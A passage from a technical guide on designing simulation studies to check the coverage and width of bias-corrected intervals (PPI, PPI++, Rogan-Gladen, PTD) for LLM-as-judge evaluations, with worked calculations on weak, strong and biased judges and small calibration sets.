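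A programmer who seeds the random number generator once and saves its state at each repetition can rebuild any dataset that gave a strange result. GLIDE's notebook *Scientific Validity of PPI++ for Mean Estimation*, which contains the full simulation code, instead uses seed 0 for the first repetition, 1 for the second and so on. This also makes every dataset reproducible, but the notebook passes the same seed to the data generator and to the routine that picks items for labelling. The generator draws one number between 0 and 1 for each item and gives a human label of 0 to items whose number is below 0.45. If the picking routine drew the same numbers again and chose the 500 items with the lowest, every labelled item would have the label 0. The notebook's labels-only interval covers θ properly, so its routine evidently works in some other way, but using a single stream of random numbers removes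 the risk.

Some datasets will give a method no answer at all. With 50 human labels and a true rate of 97%, about 22% of calibration sets contain no bad item, and the plain Rogan-Gladen estimate then has no specificity to work with. Dropping those repetitions would mean measuring coverage only on the easier datasets. White and colleagues suggest programming whatever an analyst would do next, and reporting the number of failures as a result in its own right. (The adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval has such a fallback built in, because its imaginary observations set the specificity to one half.)

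### An artificial judge from three numbers

To draw a human label and a verdict together, a program needs the probabilities of the four possible pairs. The binary generator in GLIDE's *Data Simulators* computes them from θ, p and the correlation ρ between labels and verdicts:

D = √(θ(1 − θ)p(1 − p))

P(label 1, verdict 1) = θp + ρD

P(label 1, verdict 0) = θ − P(label 1, verdict 1)

P(label 0, verdict 1) = p − P(label 1, verdict 1)

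P(label 0, verdict 0) = 1 − θ − p + P(label 1, verdict 1)

If the verdicts were independent of the labels, both would be 1 with probability θp, which is 0.275 here. The correlation adds ρD to that probability, where D is the product of the two standard deviations, 0.2487. With ρ = 0.5, the judge correctly accepts 0.275 + 0.124 = 0.399 of all items. Good items make up 0.55 of the total, so it wrongly rejects 0.151. It accepts 0.50 in all, so it wrongly accepts 0.101. The remaining 0.349 are bad items that it correctly rejects.

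The error rates follow by division. Sensitivity is 0.399/0.55 = 0.73, specificity is 0.349/0.45 = 0.78, and J is 0.50. J nearly equals ρ because

J = ρ√(p(1 − p)/(θ(1 − θ)))

and the two variances under the root are almost the same in this setting.

| ρ | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | q1 | q0 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
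| 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.151 | 0.101 | 0.349 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.499 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.449 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The correlation cannot go much above 0.9. Out of 100 items, 55 are good and the judge accepts 50, so it must reject at least five good ones. The share of all items that are bad but accepted is p(1 − θ) − ρD, which reaches zero at ρ = 0.225/0.2487 = 0.905. Any higher correlation would make this share negative, and GLIDE's code stops with an error. A larger bias lowers the maximum correlation. With the means from R-Judge, 0.525 and 0.655, no judge could have a correlation above 0.76.

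When ρ is close to its ceiling, the artificial judge errs almost entirely in one direction. At ρ = 0.9 it accepts about one in 400 bad items, so more than half of all calibration sets with 500 labels contain no wrongly accepted item. The library's default values (θ = 0.7, p = 0.6, ρ = 0.8) have the same problem, because ρ is just under its ceiling of 0.802. They produce a judge with a specificity of 99.9%, so nearly all its errors are rejections of good items.

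GLIDE's validation raises ρ while holding both means fixed, which keeps the bias at five points and improves sensitivity and specificity together. Lee and colleagues instead set θ, q1 and q0 directly. When θ changes in their setup, the judge stays the same and the system under evaluation gets better or worse, so the bias changes too. Both schemes can describe every possible binary judge, but the second is easier to use in a large grid because every combination of θ, q1 and q0 is possible.

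### Two intervals with known answers

The labels-only interval is the positive control, which should succeed, and the judge-only interval is the negative control, which should fail. White and colleagues recommend such cases because a programmer can find mistakes in the code by comparing its output with an answer known in advance.

The judge-only interval uses all 1,500 verdicts, so its standard error is 0.5/√1,500 = 0.0129 and the bias of 0.05 is 3.9 standard errors. A nominal 90% interval then covers the true value about 1.3% of the time, or in 13 of 1,000 repetitions. If it covered the true value in 200 repetitions, the control would still fail as intended, but the result would reveal a bug, perhaps that the generator gives the judge too little bias. The control is no use near the balance point, where the judge's errors cancel.

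GLIDE describes the labels-only method as always valid, but this is true only when labels are plentiful. With 50 labels and a true rate of 90%, the textbook 95% interval contains 0.90 exactly when the number of bad items is between 3 and 10, which has a binomial probability of 87.9%. The positive control should therefore show 87.9% coverage in this setting, and a simulation that returned 95% would be wrong. The expected coverage can be computed for any m and θ in a few lines of code. Using it as the baseline also makes the comparison with other methods fairer, since a correction with 88% coverage here would do no worse than the human labels alone.

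### How many repetitions

Simulated coverage is an estimate with standard error √(c(1 − c)/R), where c is the true coverage and R is the number of repetitions. At 90% coverage, 1,000 repetitions give √(0.09/1,000) = 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points, so a correct method will often show 89% or 91%. With 500 repetitions, the standard error is 1.34 points. The number of repetitions run can easily differ from the number intended. For example, GLIDE's PPI++ notebook defines a count of 1,000 but never passes it to the function that runs the repetitions, and the default in GLIDE's *Scientific Validation* code is 500.

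Suppose a nominal 95% interval really covers 93% of the time. At 500 repetitions the standard error is about one point, so the gap is two standard errors, which sounds like enough. But the simulated figure varies around 93%, and about half the time it lands above 93%, too close to 95% to raise the alarm. To catch the fault 80% of the time, with a two-sided test that wrongly accuses a correct interval 5% of the time, the number of repetitions must be

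R = [(1.96√(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.84√(0.93 × 0.07))/0.02]² ≈ 1,030

Catching it 90% of the time takes about 1,420. Halving the gap to one point roughly quadruples these numbers.

Morris and colleagues instead choose R to reach a given standard error. A standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 repetitions if coverage is 95% and 10,000 if it is 50%, the worst case. Few researchers do either calculation. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 articles with simulation studies from one volume of a medical statistics journal. Of the 87 that reported the number of repetitions, only four justified it, and 93 of the 100 did not mention Monte Carlo error.

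### GLIDE's pass rule

GLIDE puts a confidence interval around the simulated coverage and fails a method only if the whole of that interval is below the nominal level. With a 90% interval, a method passes when

simulated coverage + 1.645 × its standard error ≥ nominal level

For a nominal 90% interval and 1,000 repetitions, a method passes if at least 884 of the intervals contain the true value. A method with exactly 90% coverage fails this test about 4% of the time.

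That is a low error rate for one setting, but simulations usually cover many. If the settings use separate random numbers, a correct method has about a 31% chance of failing at least one of nine and an 80% chance of failing at least one of 40. One isolated failure in a table of 40 is therefore expected even from a correct method. A programmer can require stronger evidence in each setting by dividing a 5% error rate by 40, which raises the multiplier from 1.645 to 3.02. Detecting 93% coverage four times out of five then takes about 1,900 repetitions. It may be simpler to decide beforehand to rerun any failing setting with 10,000 repetitions and count only the second run. At that size, a two-point shortfall in coverage is about eight standard errors.

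The second run needs a new seed, because a longer run with the old seed begins with the same data and so partly repeats the first result (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2022, *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*).

GLIDE's code uses the seeds 0, 1, 2 and so on in every setting, so the settings share their random numbers. The cutoff between human labels 0 and 1 is 1 − θ at every value of ρ, so all nine correlations in the validation use the same human labels on the same items and pick the same 500 for annotation. The nine results for the labels-only control therefore come from a single experiment. For the corrected intervals, the simulated data overlap only partly between correlations, but a chance failure at one correlation will tend to reappear at the next and can look like a trend. Sharing random numbers makes comparisons between settings more precise, which is a reason to do it as long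 as nobody counts the settings as independent tests.

The rule also treats a method as valid until the data show otherwise, and a small simulation provides little evidence. With 50 repetitions, a nominal 90% method can pass with 41 hits, a simulated coverage of 82%. An evaluator who wants positive evidence could instead require the lower end of the interval to be above, say, 93% for a nominal 95% method. A method with true coverage of 95% then needs about 1,100 repetitions to pass nine times out of ten, and running too few leads it to fail.

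Overcoverage always passes. An interval from 0 to 1 contains every possible θ, so it has 100% coverage and passes in every setting. However, a nominal 90% interval that really covers 99% of the time is about 57% wider than it needs to be, and offsetting the extra width would take roughly two and a half times as much data.

### Width beside coverage

The variance formulas for each method give the results a correct run should return at ρ = 0.5. The last column is GLIDE's effective sample size, which is the number of labels multiplied by the squared ratio of the labels-only interval width to the method's interval width.

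| Interval | Expected coverage | Expected width | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | about 90% | 0.073 | 500 |
| Judge only | 1.3% | 0.042 | 1,485 |
| PPI | about 90% | 0.090 | 331 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 0.067 | 600 |
| Rogan-Gladen | about 90% | 0.164 | 100 |

The sensible order is to check coverage first and compare widths only among the methods that pass. PPI++ and Rogan-Gladen have indistinguishable coverage, but PPI++ makes 500 labels as informative as 600, while Rogan-Gladen makes them only as informative as 100. The judge-only interval is easily the narrowest, and by the formula it is worth 1,485 human labels, but that number is meaningless because the interval almost never contains the truth. In the review by Morris and colleagues, about half of the studies (42 of 79) measured coverage, but only 14% measured interval length.

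Good coverage can also come from two errors that cancel. Morris and colleagues found this in a simulated drug trial, where one model's estimates were off by about a tenth of the true effect but 96% of its nominal 95% intervals contained the truth. The model's standard errors were 11.5% too large, which made up for the bias. With a larger sample, the bias would probably have lowered coverage. To catch such errors, the pseudocode stores each estimate and its standard error. If the average estimate differs from θ by more than Monte Carlo error allows, the method is biased. If the average standard error differs from the actual spread of the estimates, the intervals have the wrong width. It also helps to check how many intervals contain the method's own average estimate. For the judge-only interval that share is about 90%, which confirms that the interval has the right width but the wrong centre.

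### Choosing the settings

GLIDE's validation varies only ρ and holds θ, p, m and n fixed. Varying one factor at a time gives results that are easy to plot, but it misses failures that occur only when two factors change together. At θ = 0.55 with 500 labels, the calibration set has about 225 bad items. Raising θ to 0.95 leaves 25 of them, and cutting the labels to 50 instead leaves 22 or 23. A method that estimates specificity can handle either change alone. Making both changes leaves two or three bad items on average, and 8% of calibration sets have none. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to cross the factors fully, simulating every combination of their values.

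Crossing all the factors takes little compute for binary verdicts. Four values of θ, five of J, four of m and three of n make 240 settings, and 2,000 repetitions of each make 480,000 datasets. All the intervals in the table depend only on a few counts, so the program can draw the counts directly instead of simulating individual items. Bootstrap intervals take more compute, since each one may need a thousand resamples. For slow methods, Morris and colleagues suggest either a partial crossing or varying one factor at a time, using the results to predict what should happen at the most extreme combination, then running that combination and investigating if the prediction is wrong.

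The grid needs to be final before the results come in, because changing it afterward can make a method look better than it is. Pawel and colleagues demonstrated this with a prediction method they invented and did not expect to improve on the standard one it modified. They registered a simulation protocol and found that the two methods performed almost identically. They then made the invented method look superior by changing the data generator to include a nonlinear effect and cases where few variables mattered, dropping the standard method from the comparison, and reporting only the favorable conditions.

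Someone running a coverage study may be tempted to leave out the values of θ where a correction fails, switch from 95% to 90% intervals because those happened to pass, or decide afterwards how to count datasets that produced no interval. A plan written in advance should therefore list the settings, the nominal level, the number of repetitions, the treatment of missing intervals and the pass rule, and the results should include every listed setting. Pawel and colleagues recommend registering such a plan publicly. That helps, though someone can easily run a ten-minute simulation before registering the plan. Settings thought of later are often worth running, as long as the write-up marks them as later additions.

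### When the generator shares the estimator's assumptions

Morris and colleagues ask whether a data generator favors some methods over others, and in this field it nearly always does. A simulation that draws its verdicts from a judge with constant error rates satisfies the main assumption of the Rogan-Gladen correction by construction. GLIDE draws independent pairs from one distribution and picks the labelled items at random, which is what PPI requires. Good coverage in these simulations is therefore no evidence that real judges and labelling meet these assumptions.

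Adding realistic detail may not help. GLIDE's second generator gives every item a difficulty, and the correlation between label and verdict is lower for hard items. In the running example, the correlation ranges from about 0.14 to 0.86. These differences average out, so an item drawn at random still has probabilities of 0.399, 0.151, 0.101 and 0.349 for the four label-verdict pairs. For a method that ignores the difficulty scores, the data are statistically the same as before. The same argument applies to any generator of binary labels and verdicts, as long as the items are independent and the labelled ones are a random sample. Everything about the questions, the answers and the judge then reduces to four probabilities that sum to one, and the simple generator can already produce any such set.

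A crossed grid over θ, the two error rates, m and n can therefore show nearly all there is to learn about the case where the assumptions hold. To learn more, the programmer has to break an assumption on purpose. Suppose half of the items are easy and half are hard. Of the easy items, 70% are good, and the judge is right 90% of the time. Of the hard items, 40% are good, and the judge is right 60% of the time. The true rate of good items is 0.55. PPI works well on this population if the 500 labelled items are a random sample. If the only change is to draw all 500 from the easy half, while the 1,000 judge-only items remain an even mix, the PPI estimate centres on 0.61 and its 90% interval covers the truth about 11% of the time.

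## Testing with a weak judge and few human labels

A weak judge and a small calibration set damage an interval in different ways. A weak judge mainly makes the interval wider, as the comparison of intervals showed, and the coverage can still be correct. A small calibration set can make the coverage wrong, because the normal approximation needs enough labels. The approximation can fail even with an excellent judge, and in some ways an excellent judge makes the failure more likely.

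If a judge accepts every good item and wrongly accepts 8% of the bad ones, then at θ = 0.5 it errs on 4% of all items and its expected score is p = 0.54. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, PPI only has to estimate the judge's average error, which it does by dividing the number of wrong acceptances in the calibration set by m. That number is binomial, so we can calculate the coverage of the 95% interval without simulation.

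| Human labels (m) | Chance that the set contains no judge error | PPI coverage | Labels-only coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44% | 56% | 96% |
| 50 | 13% | 87% | 94% |
| 75 | 5% | 80% | 94% |
| 200 | 0.03% | 90% | 94% |
| 500 | almost 0 | 93% | 95% |

If the calibration set contains no judge errors, PPI estimates both the average error and its standard error as zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0.54 and misses the true value. Coverage is lower with 75 labels than with 50 because of the calibration sets with exactly one error. One error in 50 labels gives an interval for the error rate that extends past 4%, while one error in 75 gives an interval that stops at 3.9%.

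The variance formula implies that this judge makes each human label as informative as about 6.5 labels without the judge, so an evaluator with 50 labels would be especially tempted to trust it. A judge no better than chance doesn't create this risk, because PPI++ gives it almost no weight and stays close to the labels-only interval. A simulation therefore has to vary the judge's quality and the number of labels separately, and it should include strong judges with few labels.

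### A grid of weak judges

Chen and colleagues varied judge quality and the number of human labels together in a simulation with 2,000 items per repetition. They set sensitivity and specificity independently to 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, labelled 1%, 5% or 10% of the items (about 20, 100 or 200), and varied θ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They ran 1,000 repetitions for each of the 243 combinations. All intervals were nominal 90% intervals on the log-odds scale. The main results are for judges with equal sensitivity and specificity.

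The uncorrected interval undercovered badly except near θ = 0.5, where this kind of judge has no bias. Coverage stayed near 90% for PPI, PPI++, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator. Rogan-Gladen tended to overcover, especially when the judge was weak and labels were few.

The overcoverage comes from intervals so wide that they exclude almost nothing. With 200 labels, θ = 0.1 and both error rates at 40%, the large-sample formula gives the Rogan-Gladen estimate a standard error of 0.18, nearly twice θ. If the estimates were normally distributed, about 29% would fall below zero, where log odds are undefined, so the program has to substitute another value. An estimate of 0.02 with that standard error gives an interval from almost 0 to almost 1.

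At q0 = q1 = 0.6, Chen and colleagues report that the Rogan-Gladen intervals are roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals, with a range of 3 to 15 times depending on the share of items with labels. The range is partly explained by the fact that no interval for a proportion can be wider than 1. With 20 labels and θ = 0.5, a typical PPI++ interval is already about 0.35 wide, so the ratio can't go much above 3. With 200 labels and θ = 0.1, it is about 0.07 wide, so the ratio could be as high as 14.

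PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. The variance formulas suggest that reductions this large occur mainly when θ is far from one half. For the weakest judge with 200 labels, the formulas give a reduction of 48% at θ = 0.1 but only 25% at θ = 0.5.

Rogan-Gladen was also noticeably biased with 20 labels, because it divides by an estimate of J that can be close to zero. If 10 of the labelled items are good and 10 are bad, and the judge is right 60% of the time on each kind, the estimated J is exactly zero in 12% of calibration sets, so the correction gives no estimate. In another 13%, the estimated J is negative, so a higher judge score lowers the estimated quality. Calibration sets are often less balanced. Chen and colleagues describe sets with only about three good items, in which the typical error in the estimated sensitivity was 0.3, larger than their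 weakest judge's true J of 0.2.

Lee and colleagues derive a rough minimum for a balanced calibration set and a judge with q0 = q1 = q. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has less bias than the raw score at every θ once m is well above

2q/(2q − 1)²

This comes to about 3 labels at q = 0.9, 30 at q = 0.6 and 110 at q = 0.55. These counts concern only bias, and an estimate with little bias can still have an interval too wide to be useful.

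The results for 20 labels also depend on how the program handles calibration sets with no good items, which make up about 12% of sets of that size at θ = 0.1. The mean human label in these sets is zero, so neither the labels-only method nor PPI++ can produce a log-odds interval. For the labels-only method, binomial probabilities give a coverage of 84% if the program counts these sets as misses and 95% if it drops them. A reader can't interpret "near nominal" for this setting without knowing which rule the program used.

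Every judge in the grid is wrong on at least a fifth of the items, so the grid provides little evidence about strong judges that are rarely wrong, like the one in the table above.

### What a judge is worth in human labels

Martinon and colleagues tested a wider range of judges, with ρ from 0.1 to 0.9, using Predict-Then-Debias (PTD), a bootstrap relative of PPI++. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PTD for Mean Estimation* uses the setting of the previous section's running example (500 human labels and 1,000 judge-only items) and 500 bootstrap redraws per interval.

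Coverage of the nominal 90% interval stayed close to 90% at all nine correlations. GLIDE also varied the nominal level from 55% to 95% at correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and coverage tracked the nominal level throughout. The average width fell from about 0.072 at a correlation of 0.1 to 0.049 at 0.9, compared with 0.073 for the labels alone. Martinon and colleagues get their effective sample size of about 1,100 from the width of 0.049.

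The PPI++ variance parabola predicts these figures. A parabola A − 2Bλ + Cλ² has its lowest value at A − B²/C. Here A is the labels-only variance, and B²/C works out to a share ρ²n/(m + n) of it, so

effective sample size = m / (1 − ρ²n/(m + n))

At ρ = 0.9, this formula gives the effective sample size of 1,087 calculated earlier. It also roughly fits R-Judge. With 100 expert labels, 468 judge-only conversations and a correlation of 0.59, the formula gives 140, and Martinon and colleagues measured 143.

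| ρ | 500 labels and 1,000 verdicts | 500 labels and unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 503 | 505 |
| 0.2 | 514 | 521 |
| 0.3 | 532 | 549 |
| 0.5 | 600 | 667 |
| 0.7 | 743 | 980 |
| 0.9 | 1,087 | 2,632 |

The gain from a judge depends on the square of the correlation, so judges of middling quality add little. Even with unlimited verdicts, the correlation must reach 0.71 for the effective sample size to be double the number of human labels. Extra verdicts also add much more when the judge is strong. At ρ = 0.9, an unlimited supply raises the effective sample size from 1,087 to 2,632, but at ρ = 0.2 it adds the equivalent of only seven labels.

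GLIDE's decision guide recommends PTD for evaluations with fewer than 50 human labels, but the published PTD simulation uses 500, where the normal approximation already works well for this θ. The simulation shows that the code works and that a poor judge doesn't harm coverage, but it doesn't show that PTD solves the small-sample problem.

### A judge that is right 60% of the time

Some grading tasks are hard enough that even the best models are weak judges. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher, with strong confidence, scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale.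 Other researchers agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near chance, although both were among the top performers on general tests of AI agents.

Suppose a lab uses Fable 5 to compare two systems that write research proposals, and experts prefer each system's proposal about half the time. If the judge is equally accurate whichever system deserves to win, then q0 = q1 = 0.6 and J = 0.2. Both means are 0.5, so ρ is also 0.2. With unlimited verdicts the effective sample size is

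m / (1 − 0.04) = 1.042m

So 100 expert comparisons plus any number of Fable 5 verdicts give about the same precision as 104 expert comparisons. The interval would have valid coverage and be about 2% narrower than one based on the 100 expert comparisons alone.

The 4% figure depends on the errors being symmetric. If the judge always recognised a win for one system and was right about only 20% of the other's wins, it would still be right 60% of the time. Its rare verdicts for the second system would always be correct, however, which would raise ρ to 0.33 and the gain to 12.5%. The study has only 92 pairs, so the confidence interval for each model's accuracy is about ten points either way. With symmetric errors, an accuracy of 50% adds nothing and one of 70% adds 19%. Another researcher who agreed 77% of the time would add 41% if used as the judge.

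The judge's settings can make as much difference as the choice of model. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at maximum effort. At 48%, its verdicts would be practically worthless. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the researchers averaged over both orders. A lab that shows each pair in only one order could have a weaker judge than the published accuracy suggests.

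Fable 5's accuracy also varied by kind of pair. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues trace part of the problem to models giving too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question, which the researchers had been told not to focus on. A separate PPI++ weight for each kind of pair could make use of even the wrong verdicts, since a negative weight reverses them. But 18 pairs are too few to show that the pattern is real.

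### Why intervals fail when labels are few

The variance formula treats the best weight λ as known, but PPI++ estimates it from the calibration set. With unlimited verdicts and a weak judge, the noise in that estimate adds roughly 1/m of the labels-only variance, while the judge removes a share ρ². The judge therefore helps only if ρ² is larger than about 1/m, or equivalently if

m > 1/ρ²

A judge with ρ = 0.2 needs about 25 labels to be useful, and one with ρ = 0.1 needs about 100. The usual standard error leaves out the noise that makes this many labels necessary. With 20 labels and a weak judge, this omission makes the interval about 2.5% too narrow, which lowers coverage by roughly half a percentage point at the 95% level.

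Using the normal quantile causes a loss of similar size because it ignores the uncertainty in the estimated standard error. Student's t distribution accounts for this uncertainty. With 20 labels, it raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 2.09, making the interval 7% wider. With 50 labels, the increase is under 3%. This correction is easy to make, but it assumes that the estimate's errors are roughly symmetric around zero.

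Skewed errors break that assumption. The strong judge from the opening example rarely errs, and only in one direction. With 200 labels, its 95% PPI interval lies entirely above the true value in 9.5% of calibration sets and entirely below it in 0.7%. Nearly all the misses come from sets that happen to contain too few wrong acceptances, so those intervals make the system look better than it is. A multiplier from the t distribution doesn't fix this because it widens both sides equally. In the 75-label case with one observed error, the t interval for the judge's error rate still ends just below 4%.

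The bootstrap can adapt to skew in the sample because its interval can have unequal sides, but it can only redraw items that the sample contains. If 50 calibration items include no judge error, every redrawn set of 50 also has none, and the bootstrap interval is as overconfident as the normal one. This happens 13% of the time for the strong judge with 50 labels, so PTD's coverage could not exceed 87%, however many redraws it used.

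When a cell is empty, meaning that a combination of human label and verdict never occurs in the calibration set, handling it requires information from outside the sample. The adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval supplies some by adding imaginary observations. Suppose the judge makes no errors on 25 good and 25 bad calibration items and accepts 54% of an unlimited test set. The imaginary observations lower its estimated accuracy on both good and bad items from 1 to 26/27, and the 95% interval becomes 0.49 to 0.60. This interval contains the true value of 0.50, but the PPI interval, a single point at 0.54, does not. Dividing by J reduces precision only slightly here because J is high for this judge.

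Log-odds intervals help when the estimate is near 0 or 1, but they need a fallback for samples in which a rare outcome never appears.

More labels eventually fix all of these faults, but the number needed depends on the rarest event that affects the estimate. For a 95% chance of seeing an event at least once, the number of labels must be about three divided by the event's rate, which is 75 labels at a rate of 4% and 150 at 2%. The opening table shows that seeing the event once may still not be enough.

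Choosing which items to label can help more than labelling additional ones. The strong judge errs only on bad items, and the Rogan-Gladen estimator works with any mixture of good and bad items in the calibration set. With 40 bad items and 10 good ones, the chance that the calibration set contains no judge errors falls from 13% to under 4%. The extra bad items could come from a collection of known failures, as long as they are typical of the failures in the test set.

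GLIDE's threshold of about 50 labels is therefore only a rough guide. Martinon and colleagues apply it to each group when an analysis divides the items into groups, but their own R-Judge exercise spread 100 labels over five application areas, an average of 20 each. Coverage still followed the nominal level. Close to half the items were unsafe and the judge made many errors of one kind, so the full sample was unlikely to lack the events that mattered most. Even 200 labels were too few for the strong judge in the opening table.

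### When human labels alone are better

Rogan-Gladen beats the labels alone only with an accurate judge, and even then only over part of the range of θ. Lee and colleagues work out that part for unlimited verdicts and a large calibration set. If sensitivity and specificity both equal q, the correction has the lower variance only when θ is between

1/2 − √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)) and 1/2 + √(1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²))

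When judge accuracy q is below about 0.854, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than the human labels alone at every failure rate θ. It is more precise for θ between 0.17 and 0.83 at q = 0.90, and between 0.06 and 0.94 at q = 0.95. For a 5% failure rate and a 90%-accurate judge, it would therefore be better to ignore the judge than to use Rogan-Gladen. With 200 human labels, Rogan-Gladen would be only as precise as about 68 labels used alone, whereas PPI++ would be as precise as about 268.

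Lee and colleagues also give a version for finite calibration sets, which allows for chance variation in the numbers of good and bad items. With 200 labels and a 95% guarantee, this version applies only when θ is between about 0.10 and 0.90, so it excludes the rare failures that safety evaluations often measure.

The choice between PPI++ and using labels alone is mostly about cost, because with enough labels the PPI++ interval is never wider than the labels-only one. Suppose an expert label costs $5 and a verdict costs 2 cents, in line with the gap Martinon and colleagues describe. An evaluator with 100 labels could spend $20 on 1,000 verdicts. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2, those verdicts would be worth 3.8 extra labels, or $19, so the evaluator might as well buy four more labels and avoid the extra assumptions. With the R-Judge correlation of 0.59, the same verdicts would be worth about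 46 labels, or $230.

A judge can add only limited information when it is no more accurate than the system it grades, as can happen with the newest models. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* concerns this kind of limit, which a short calculation demonstrates for binary labels. Suppose a system answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the judge gives the wrong verdict on at least 20 of the answers. For a judge better than chance, the most informative pattern is to reject all 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones. The 60 accepted answers then need no further checking, but a rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong.

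The variance of a label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 is 0.25. Only 40% of the answers are in that position, so the average remaining variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. Without the judge it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Unlimited verdicts therefore multiply the value of the human labels by at most 0.16/0.10 = 1.6. For any accuracy θ above one half, the same calculation gives

θ(1 − θ) / [2(1 − θ) × 0.25] = 2θ

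The multiplier is below 2, so in large samples such a judge saves less than half of the human labels. For a system that is right 60% of the time, the multiplier is at most 1.2, so 100 human labels with unlimited verdicts are worth no more than 120 human labels alone.

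## Testing with a biased judge, and with bias that differs between models

A correction can remove a judge's bias only if the calibration set shows how large the bias is. The bias is easiest to measure when the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration and test sets. It is harder to measure when it depends on the item, and harder still when an evaluator measures it on one model's answers and uses it to correct another model's scores.

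### The same error rates throughout

Lee and colleagues ran their main simulation under the easy condition. Their judge always has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9, and θ ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. At each value of θ, they generated 10,000 artificial evaluations, each with 1,000 test verdicts and 200 calibration items. They compared the uncorrected 95% interval with the adjusted Rogan-Gladen interval.

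The adjusted interval had close to 95% coverage for all 21 values, with a Monte Carlo error of about 0.2 percentage points. The uncorrected interval had almost no coverage for most of them. The pattern was the same for every combination of sensitivity and specificity set to 0.7 or 0.9, and with 500 calibration items instead of 200.

The calibration set in the coverage runs contained 100 good and 100 bad items whatever the value of θ, which helped the correction. At θ = 0.05, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten good items, so the estimated sensitivity would be much noisier. The good coverage at extreme values of θ is therefore evidence about deliberately balanced calibration sets.

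The uncorrected interval does work at a few values of θ. The judge's expected score is 0.6θ + 0.3, and a binomial calculation gives approximately this coverage:

| θ | Expected score | Bias | Coverage of the uncorrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 | 2% |
| 0.65 | 0.69 | +0.04 | 22% |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | +0.02 | 70% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 66% |
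| 0.85 | 0.81 | −0.04 | 9% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 | 0% |

Coverage recovers around the balance point of 0.75. In a typical test set of 1,000 responses at that point, the judge wrongly accepts 75 bad responses and wrongly rejects 75 good ones, so its 150 errors cancel in the average.

Coverage for this judge is above 90% only when θ is between about 0.73 and 0.77, and more verdicts would narrow that range. Someone who simulated only θ = 0.75 would wrongly conclude that the judge needs no correction. This mistake is easy to make because a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity has its balance point at θ = 0.5, which is also a natural default for a quick simulation.

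Whether errors cancel also depends on the estimand. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that grades 1,000 conference papers on a six-point scale and avoids the extremes. Its average grade matched the true average of 3.55, but it put only 20% of the papers in the top two categories, where 25% belonged. An uncorrected interval for the share of strong papers would usually have missed the true share, even though one for the average grade would have looked fine.

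### Bias that depends on the item

A real judge's sensitivity and specificity vary with the answers it judges. It may be lenient towards long answers or weak on a particular subject. In data from Fiedler, for example, Mistral Large had a J of 0.40 on one model's answers to math questions and 0.09 on the same model's answers to biology questions.

For both PPI and Rogan-Gladen, this variation averages out in an interval for the overall mean, provided that the labelled items are a random sample. The item difficulties in GLIDE's second generator average out in the same way.

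A subgroup's mean has no such protection. Suppose half of the answers are long and half are short, and 60% of each kind are good. The judge is too generous to long answers and too strict with short ones:

| | Long answers | Short answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Judge's expected score | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
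| Score minus the overall average error (0.03) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The correction works when applied to all answers together. If an evaluator applies it to each length separately, long answers appear 28 points better than short ones, though the two are equally good. With 200 random labels and 500 verdicts for each length, the 95% intervals for the two subgroups would have about 4% and 5% coverage.

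The repair is to correct each subgroup with its own labels. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, do this with several cheap signals at once, such as judge scores and a model's stated confidence. Their estimator is a local form of PPI++:

subgroup estimate = (mean label) − β × (mean signal on labelled items − mean signal on all items)

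Taking every mean within the subgroup keeps the estimate unbiased for any fixed β, even if the signal is badly biased in that subgroup. The same holds for any fixed λ in PPI++.

Estimates for separate subgroups are less precise. In the example, each subgroup has about 100 labels, so the PPI++ standard error for long answers is 0.043, compared with 0.030 for all answers. If the answers were split by ten subjects instead of two lengths, each subject would have about 20 labels, and the small-sample failures described in the previous section would return.

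Answer length may affect judges less than it used to. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models as judges and measured a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all of them, far smaller than work from 2023 had suggested. It also found severe position bias in judges that gave very consistent verdicts. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that stronger judges had less position and verbosity bias but still had some, and recommends reporting results by dataset slice.

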